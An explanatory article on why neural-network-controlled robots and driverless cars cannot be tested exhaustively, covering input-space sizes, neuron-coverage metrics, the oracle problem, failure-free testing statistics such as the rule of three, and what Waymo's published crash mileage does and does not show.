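# Why robots run by neural networks cannot be tested exhaustively, and why their rare classification errors surprise people

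## What does a neural network decide in a robot, and what would it mean to test it completely?

Many robots now depend on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from large sets of numbers tuned on example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Driverless taxis use them to find pedestrians and traffic lights in camera images, and robot arms and humanoids use them to turn images into movements. Engineers test these machines before letting them work near people. An exhaustive test would try every input the network could ever receive and check every output. This is possible for some small programs but not for a network that takes in camera images, so some of its errors stay undiscovered however long engineers test it. The errors that later come to light often baffle the people who built the system.

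### From a camera frame to a motor command

When a driverless car approaches someone at a crossing, its camera sends the software a frame, which is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. In the classical design, the frame then passes through a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design stage by stage.

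Perception comes first. A *classifier* is a network that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of a set of categories. In a car it usually works as part of a detector, which draws boxes around regions of the frame and gives each a category and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.94". The software discards boxes with low scores. A tracker matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames, so that intermittent detections become one object with a position and a speed. A prediction module forecasts where that object will go over the next several seconds, and a planner picks a path for the car. Control software then converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

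The car slows down, so it captures the next frame from a slightly different place and at a lower speed, and the chain runs again. Engineers call a cycle like this a *closed loop* when the robot's action changes what its sensors receive next.

Because a robot processes one frame after another, it can tolerate some isolated errors, but one mistake can also lead to more. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car in the road ahead. A single miss has no effect there, because the tracker loses the stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. By a physical calculation, five further misses, making fourteen in a row, lead to a crash. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* how errors can compound in networks that imitate human drivers. A small deviation takes the car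 into a position that is rare in the training data, which makes the next output more likely to be wrong, and the errors build up until the car leaves its route or hits something.

### How training sets the weights

The classifier only does arithmetic. It multiplies the pixel values by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this over many layers until it produces one score per category. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the scores.

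Training needs examples that people have labelled: an image x₁ with its correct category y₁, an image x₂ with y₂, and so on up to n. A loss function gives a small number when the network's scores favour the right category and a large one when they do not. The training program computes the average loss,

L(w) = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n],

where w stands for all the weights together. It then works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the new w is w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the list of those slopes and η is the size of the step. After a great many such steps on batch after batch of examples, the engineers stop and freeze the weights.

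This procedure includes no written definition of a pedestrian. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Suppose engineers teach a car to avoid people by having volunteers in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network may learn to respond to arms and legs, or to orange shirts. Both rules give a low loss on images of the volunteers, and the file of weights contains only numbers, not a statement of which rule the network uses.

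In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) doubt that engineers or anyone else can supply the missing definition in full, since people seem to hold such categories partly as rules and partly as remembered examples. The dictionary definition of a pedestrian considered in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), "a person going on foot", excludes a wheelchair user if an engineer takes it literally. A training set cannot replace the definition, because it covers only its own members, while a specification covers every input of a kind, possibly infinitely many.

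Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, would still apply to a program that has no specification or that engineers cannot read. Without a specification, only about half of the testing methods still apply, even if engineers can read the program. With a specification but an unreadable program, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do (the ones that check a design against the one before it). For testing, then, lacking a specification is a much bigger problem than being unable to read the program.

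### Controllers that learn the whole task

Many recent robots have merged the modules. A *learned controller* is a network that turns sensor readings into commands such as steering, braking or moving an arm. An *end-to-end* design trains everything between sensor and command as one piece. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two usual phases of training. The network first learns to copy human drivers. Engineers then refine it by reinforcement learning, which replaces the human example with a numerical reward for such things as wider safety margins. Much of this refinement happens in simulation. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

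The label "end-to-end" covers more than it used to. Guan and colleagues point out that many systems described this way still contain maps, object lists and safety filters, and count as end-to-end because they are trained jointly towards the final driving plan. The robotaxi company Waymo uses such a hybrid. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model passes learned internal signals between components but also produces explicit objects, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the network proposes. The system described in Waymo (2026) still pairs a fast part for immediate control with a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* plays down the contrast between the two companies. For testing, the important question is whether a system produces intermediate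 results that someone can check. If a car outputs its detections, a tester can see that it missed a pedestrian, but if it outputs only a trajectory, the tester has to judge the trajectory itself, and several different ones may be acceptable.

Neural networks called *vision-language-action models* now control some robot arms and humanoids too. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers usually take a network that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further to output movements. The model computes a "chunk" of the next several actions from camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's joint positions. One such model, π₀, takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second, so some commands must be based on an image that is already out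 of date.

*Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure's account of its own product, describes a robot whose neural networks decide even more. One network maps cameras, touch sensors and joint readings to target positions for the whole body 200 times a second. A second network, running 1,000 times a second, handles balance and contact, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered code. An engineer could have read that code, and test scores seem to be a weak substitute for doing so. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect results on standard benchmarks fail after small changes to the scene.

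### The vocabulary of testing

The *input space* is the set of all inputs a system could receive. For a classifier these are images; for a vision-language-action model, each input combines images, a sentence and joint positions. The *operating distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs where the robot is used. The *failure probability* is the chance that an input, hour or mile drawn from that distribution produces a failure. For a classifier, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define it as

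λ = the sum, over every input x that the network misclassifies, of p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that x comes next. (For inputs that vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.) An error on an image that never occurs adds nothing to λ, while an error on a common image can dominate it.

So the same network has different failure probabilities in different places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier errs on 0.1% of images in dry weather and on 2% in rain. In a city where 5% of the images show rain, its failure probability λ is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.2%. In a city where 40% show rain, λ is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.9%, which is more than four times as high. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues use this kind of re-weighting in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) to predict how a network tested under one set of conditions will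 perform under another. The method works only if the testers know how common each condition will be and have tested the network in all of them.

A *test set* is a finite collection of inputs that engineers keep out of training and use to measure errors. They also need a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the output for a test input is correct. For photographs, the oracle is usually a person who labels them. For simulated scenes, it can be the simulator itself, which records where it placed each pedestrian.

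### Errors, failures and harm

A classification error occurs when the network assigns an input to the wrong category. A system failure occurs when the robot does not do what its task requires. Harm is injury or damage. A classification error does not always cause a system failure, and a system failure does not always cause harm, although people often assume that an error will lead to harm.

O'Brien and colleagues measured how often a neural network's failures caused a collision. They trained the network to move a simulated robot towards a goal while an obstacle crossed its path, then ran it in 100,000 random scenarios. It succeeded in 90.35% of them, missed the goal without hitting anything in 4.18%, and collided in 5.47%. The harmless failures happened because the network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass, and when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches a second or less, the robot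 ran out of time. A single accuracy figure of 90% would not have separated these failures from the collisions.

The effect of a perception error also depends on the software that uses the perception output. In an experiment in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), using more computation for perception changed the safety score of one simple planner in only 5 of 1,440 traffic situations. The same detections mattered considerably for another planner, whose score got worse in 44% of the situations where it changed. The timing of an error matters too. In the simulated highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended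 in a collision.

A robot can also do harm after detecting everything correctly. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, for several end-to-end planners, 71% to 85% of collisions involved an object the planner had detected, while 10.6% to 20.7% involved one it had missed. Most of those collisions would have happened even with a perfect classifier. A complete test therefore has to cover the whole robot, not just the classifier.

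### What a complete test would require

A complete test of a classifier by itself would cover every image in the input space, each with its correct category. For a robot in a closed loop, it would cover every possible sequence of inputs, because the tracker carries information over from earlier frames and the robot's own movements affect later ones. Replaying recorded drives is not enough, since the recording continues unchanged whatever the network does. Guan and colleagues note that such open-loop tests therefore often fail to measure whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation* (Wagner, 2017) describes another difficulty, with factory robots that share a workspace with people. Their motion planners often search by random sampling, so a robot can pass a test once and fail the identical test the next time, which means each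 sequence would have to be repeated many times.

Operators can reduce the amount of testing needed by fixing an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which they permit the robot to work. As O'Brien and colleagues observe, one test per scenario tests the network completely if it always gives the same output for the same input and the scenarios form a finite list that includes everything affecting the outcome. A controller with a few coarse sensor readings might meet these conditions, but a camera can produce too many different images to test them all.

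Complete testing also requires a correct answer for every test. Software engineers use the term *oracle problem* for cases where verifying a result is "extremely difficult, or impossible" (*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, 2021). *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes one workaround, which is to run several independently built systems on the same input and investigate wherever they disagree. This reduces the labelling needed, but it misses any error that all the systems share.

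The argument that exhaustive testing is out of reach, and that the errors left over will surprise people, then has three steps:

1. Nobody can enumerate the inputs. There are too many images, and far more sequences of images, and almost none of them come with a known correct answer.
2. A sample bounds the failure rate without locating the failures. Testers who draw inputs at random from the operating distribution and find few errors can put a ceiling on λ. They still do not know which of the untested inputs would go wrong.
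3. The network's errors do not fall where people expect. Training favours any rule that lowers the loss, including the one about orange shirts, so a person who guesses the weak spots from what people find hard will often look in the wrong place.

The first step is much weaker if large groups of inputs behave alike, because one trial or one proof could then cover a whole group. The second relies on an assumption in Dong and colleagues' definition that successive inputs are independent, which consecutive video frames plainly are not. The third is a claim about human judgement as much as about networks, so testing it requires experiments with people.

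## How many inputs would a complete test have to cover?

Students of machine learning often start with a classifier for handwritten digits, which takes greyscale images 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Such an image has 784 pixels, each with one of 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible images is

256^784 ≈ 10^1,888,

a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which gives about 10^362,507 possible images. A robot in a closed loop receives sequences of images, and a sequence of T frames multiplies the exponent by T. One second of video at ten frames a second therefore has about 10^3,625,075 possible versions. Faster computers hardly help, because a machine a billion times faster takes only nine off the exponent.

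### Leaving out the noise

Nearly all of these images look like the static on an untuned television and will never come from a real street, but far too many remain to test even without them. If each of the 150,528 numbers in one photograph of a crossing can either stay the same or go up by one level, a change too small for most people to see, there are 2^150,528, or about 10^45,313, versions of that photograph. Testing one version can stand in for testing the rest only if the network classifies them all the same way.

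Testers can also shrink the count by describing scenes instead of pixels. Suppose each scene has 20 parameters, such as the time of day, the rainfall, the pedestrian's speed and the distance to the car ahead, and each parameter can take ten values. That makes 10^20 scenes. Even at a generous million simulations a second, running them all would take 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years. With only ten parameters, it would take under three hours.

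A short list of parameters is quick to test because it omits so much, and even a long list omits whatever nobody thought of. The car that learned to avoid orange shirts instead of people could pass all 10^20 tests if clothing colour were not among the 20 parameters and every simulated pedestrian wore orange. Adding clothing colour as a twenty-first parameter would expose the fault, but it would also increase the testing time from 3 million years to 30 million.

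### How testers manage with ordinary software

Nobody can test most ordinary programs exhaustively either. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second it would now take about seven months, so faster hardware can make some small problems testable. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but it had to get every one right, because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. The same is true of a robot, which will see almost none of the possible images from its camera but has to handle any of them correctly.

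Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". He was writing about testing a mechanism as a black box, and his remedy was to look inside and use its structure, which software testers do in several ways.

Software testers count *branches*. A line such as "if the speed is above 50, brake" creates two branches, and testers make sure that at least one test follows each. They rarely try to cover every path through a program, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches.

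Testers also sort inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program should handle in the same way. If a ticket machine charges passengers under 16 a child's fare, one test at age 9 can represent most ages in that group, and tests at 15 and 16 check the boundary.

*All-pairs testing* works because most bugs in ordinary software depend on one setting or on two together. The tester picks tests so that every pair of values from different settings occurs at least once. For three settings with two, three and four values, this takes 12 tests instead of 24. The reduction grows quickly with the number of settings. The 20 scene parameters have 19,000 pairs of values, and each scene contains 190 of them, so at least 100 scenes are needed, and in practice a few hundred are enough.

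These methods work poorly for a neural network, because the code that runs it is mostly the same few loops of multiplication, whatever the image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems tested, so one image can count as a complete test under branch counting.

Equivalence classes fail for a different reason. Nobody knows where a network's behaviour changes, whereas the ticket machine's programmer knows that its behaviour changes at 16. Pei and colleagues show a driving network that correctly steers left on one image of a road but steers right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. A sensible tester would have put both images in one class and tried only one.

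All-pairs testing is based on experience with bugs in hand-written code, which often depend on only one or two parameters. A network computes each output from all the pixels together, so there is less reason to expect its errors to depend on so few scene parameters. All-pairs testing can still cover many kinds of scene with few tests, but finding no errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for ordinary software.

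### Counting neurons instead of branches

Pei and colleagues followed Dijkstra's advice and looked inside the network. A *neuron* is the unit that computes one weighted sum in a layer and passes it through the non-linear function. They defined *neuron coverage* as

(number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test) ÷ (number of all neurons).

A single random input typically activated less than 10% of a network's neurons. A program altered images both to activate more neurons and to make several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks.

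Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, t. In an example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input covers four of six neurons when t is 0 but only one when t is 0.75. The measure also counts neurons one at a time, although the output depends on how they act together. One driving network in the paper's experiments has 82,669 neurons. If each is either on or off, there are up to 2^82,669 combinations, or about 10^24,886. A test set can switch on every neuron while trying hardly any of these combinations.

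Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks to find out whether higher neuron coverage makes tests better. They modified two standard methods for producing adversarial examples (inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a network misclassifies them) by adding a term that pushed more neurons to switch on. They compared coverage with the share of altered images that fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results. The researchers warn against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

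Coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into small cells. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples turn up throughout those cells, while natural images are sparse. A passed test in one cell is therefore poor evidence about the rest of that cell. The paper also suggests that earlier methods found errors because they searched for adversarial examples, and that their high coverage contributed little.

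Researchers have since proposed many refinements. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a group of measures that split each neuron's range of outputs into k sections and check which sections the tests reach. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues include a version of a criterion from ordinary software that requires tests to show each condition in a decision changing the outcome by itself. They tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which is meant for taxiing aircraft.

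Researchers have not settled on a coverage measure. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and found no consensus on how to evaluate such measures. They consider it an open question how much coverage contributes when a program uses it to generate tests.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined one of the leading measures, which uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Suppose two tests give outputs of +10 and −10 on some neuron, a variance of 100. If two more tests give +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, so extra testing lowers the score. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Running the ±5 tests first gives a final score of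 62.5, and running them last gives 100. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also defend coverage against part of the earlier criticism. They argue that a weak link between coverage and faults does not by itself discredit a measure, because a test set made up entirely of edge cases may find many faults and cover very little. This seems right, but a measure that is not for finding faults should at least show how much is left to test. An ordinary program has a definite number of branches, whereas a network's outputs vary continuously, so any division into units is the tester's own choice.

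The newest results concern transformers, the type of network behind chatbots and most vision-language-action models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 texts that each language model classified correctly. In BERT, one of the models, these texts switched on 100% of the neurons at the lowest threshold. A tester who relied on that figure would have stopped there without finding any errors, even though attack programs could get the same texts misclassified with changes as small as "medicwne" for "medicine".

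Ren and colleagues then added either misclassified texts or texts with harmless typing errors, and compared the effect on a range of coverage measures. On average, the misclassified texts raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the texts with typing errors. Most of the increase came from adding new texts of any kind. The measures were better at detecting variety, behaving as they should in 26 of 33 configurations on one test of diversity and 30 of 33 on another. Low coverage can therefore reveal that a test set lacks variety, but high coverage is no reason to stop testing. The experiments used text, so the results could differ for images from a robot's cameras.

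### Every test needs an answer

Even a tester who chooses images well has to know the right output for each one. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to label a frame. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so labelling one hour of video takes 100 hours of work. Drawing boxes around every pedestrian and vehicle would take longer. Guo and colleagues describe methods for picking out the images most worth labelling, but some of these rely on coverage, which may not be a reliable guide to errors.

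Testers can also reuse labels. If a photograph shows a pedestrian, a slightly darker copy does too, so a program can make thousands of such copies without anyone having to label them. This works only if the change is small enough that the original label is still correct. Pei and colleagues point out that larger changes need a person to check the result, and Guo and colleagues list 18 studies in which people inspected generated inputs. Scenes made in a simulator can be labelled automatically, but they can include only what someone has modelled.

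Correct answers are therefore easy to get mainly for images close to those people have already labelled, and for scenes someone has already imagined. Unfamiliar situations, which testers have most reason to examine, take the most work to label.

### Controllers small enough to test completely

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out an exception. A tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite. In practice, the set also has to be small.

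If a learned controller takes only a few numbers, engineers can round them to make the set of possible inputs small enough to test completely. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes this method for small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The engineer adds a layer that rounds each reading to the nearest point on a grid before it reaches the network, then runs the network once for every combination of grid points. The layer stays in place during operation, so the network never receives an untested input. Without rounding, the readings vary continuously, and only a mathematical proof could cover them all. The networks learned from an existing lookup table, which eases the labelling problem by supplying reference answers.

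Running each input once does not show what happens as the aircraft move and new readings arrive. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the method to this closed loop. The extended method rounds the positions and movements of the aircraft and works backwards from unsafe situations, which reduces the number of cases. It only needs to run the network, so it works for networks of any size or design, provided that there are few inputs.

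Exhaustive testing is infeasible because there are too many possible inputs. If each reading has 100 possible levels, each extra reading multiplies the number of runs needed by 100. The table assumes a million runs a second and no shortcuts.

| What the network receives | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 readings, 100 levels each | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 6 readings, 100 levels each | 10^12 | 12 days |
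| 7 readings, 100 levels each | 10^14 | 3 years |
| 8 readings, 100 levels each | 10^16 | 320 years |
| 6 × 6 image, black or white pixels | 7 × 10^10 | 19 hours |
| 7 × 7 image, black or white pixels | 6 × 10^14 | 18 years |
| 8 × 8 image, black or white pixels | 2 × 10^19 | 585,000 years |

A thousand machines in parallel would cut the time for seven readings to about a day and for eight to four months. Finer rounding increases the time: five readings with 1,000 levels each would take a single machine 32 years. Many robot arms have seven joints, so their joint angles alone are about as many readings as can practically be tested, before adding speeds or a camera. The largest image that can practically be tested is around seven pixels by seven, in black and white, which is too coarse to show a pedestrian.

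## How much testing without a failure would show that failures are rare enough?

Since nobody can try every input, testers draw a sample from the operating distribution. If they find no errors in the sample, they can calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

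(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a network with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how good the network seemed before the test.

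A classifier that labels 50,000 test images without an error could still have an error rate as high as 6 in 100,000. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so the classifier could still make about 6 errors an hour. Lowering that upper limit to one error an hour would take 324,000 test images, and lowering it to one error in a thousand hours would take 324 million, all with correct labels. A single error in a test of n images raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need over 50% more images to support the same claim.

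This calculation treats the 50,000 images as independent trials. If they come from one continuous video, they cover only 28 minutes, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. If the classifier gets either every frame in a ten-second stretch right or every frame wrong, the test contains only 167 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.006% to 1.8%.

Clustering also changes how much harm the errors do. In the earlier example of a stopped car, six isolated errors an hour would probably have no effect. The same average could come from a run of 14 misses about every two hours, and a run that long is enough to cause a crash.

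### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers met this problem long before robotaxis existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program that may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so the permitted failure probability for each input is

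10^−9 ÷ 360,000 ≈ 2.78 × 10^−15.

A system that only just meets this target fails about once in 10^10 hours. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

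By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as long, even without a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take about 340 years.

Faster testing saves time only for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a program handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time falls to 1.32 years. A flight controller and a robot that steers by camera both need at least ten inputs a second.

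Engineers also hope to save time by testing a program, fixing each bug as it appears, and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077 over six recorded stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

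Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software-reliability researchers, also studied the limits of failure-free testing in 1993. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, such a record supports only "fairly modest" claims for any feasible period of observation. A short Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior belief on the evidence, shows how modest. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

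t/(t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would fall to 10^−9 only after about 10^10 hours without a failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from that reason and not from the test.

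Littlewood also shows that debugging has diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system, engineers had found 40 faults after 6,380 seconds of testing, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th fault, they had tested for almost twelve times as long, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

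### How many miles would a car need?

Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that they cite neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini.

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

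That is the minimum, and it assumes that the fleet never kills anyone. If the cars instead have fatal accidents at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% takes more driving. The standard deviation of a count of x random events is roughly √x, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

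Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. The amount of driving needed depends mostly on which outcome the claim is about. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. They assumed fleets of about a hundred cars, but robotaxi fleets have since become much larger.

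### What Waymo's mileage supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, almost the same distance as in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. The company publishes its crash counts beside estimates of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from its published percentages, and the last column applies the rule of three.

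| Outcome of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Miles without a crash needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 14 million |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even for the rarest outcome, the usual 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. The gap has also lasted as the mileage has grown. In June, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 82%, 82% and 94% at just over 220 million miles, compared with 82%, 82% and 95% in the table.

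The human figures are estimates too. Many drivers never report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% that federal researchers think go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and says at least 841 people avoided injury. Its cars do seem to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the figure of 841 is less exact than it looks because it is the difference between an estimated number of crashes and an observed one.

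The evidence for individual cities is weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, while the human rate there is 0.22. The cars' serious-injury crash rate might be much lower than that of human drivers or somewhat higher. Waymo also had no such crashes in 21 million miles in Austin, which gives an upper limit of 0.14, too close to the human rate of 0.17 to show much. In Los Angeles, it had none in 67 million miles, which gives an upper limit of 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

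Waymo's record is still too short to show that deaths are rare enough. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* quotes a federal figure of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. A fleet would need to drive about 252 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo has driven further than that, but it does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, and it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of its three serious crashes had been fatal, barely below the national figure, and 2.9 if all three had been. The comparison is rough anyway, because the national figure includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes.

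This distinction explains much of the public argument. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compared Waymo's results at about 100 million miles to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) disagrees. Slotkin seems right about injuries, and CleanTechnica about deaths. When Waymo had driven only 25 or 30 million miles, Koopman made a similar objection in the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, saying that fewer minor crashes do not show that the cars save lives. Waymo now has good evidence on serious injuries as well, but his point about deaths is still correct.

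Waymo has done more of this work than outsiders have. Its researchers wrote the peer-reviewed study behind the method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles. The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. The crash reports and mileage files are public, so anyone can repeat the main comparison.

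### Different roads, new software and shared failures

A statistical bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas with almost no snow, and the company adjusts the human crash rates for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it lacks the necessary data on human mileage.

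In 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways after incidents that included three of its taxis entering a closed construction zone. The ban does not contradict the injury figures, because the comparison does not include freeways.

An average can also hide a risk concentrated in certain situations. Koopman calls such a risk a hot-spot in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had about 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

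The bound also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many releases. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another post to the engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that each update, and there may be one every week, could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine different versions in studies of safety technology such as automatic emergency braking, and that it reviews each release separately before putting it on the road.

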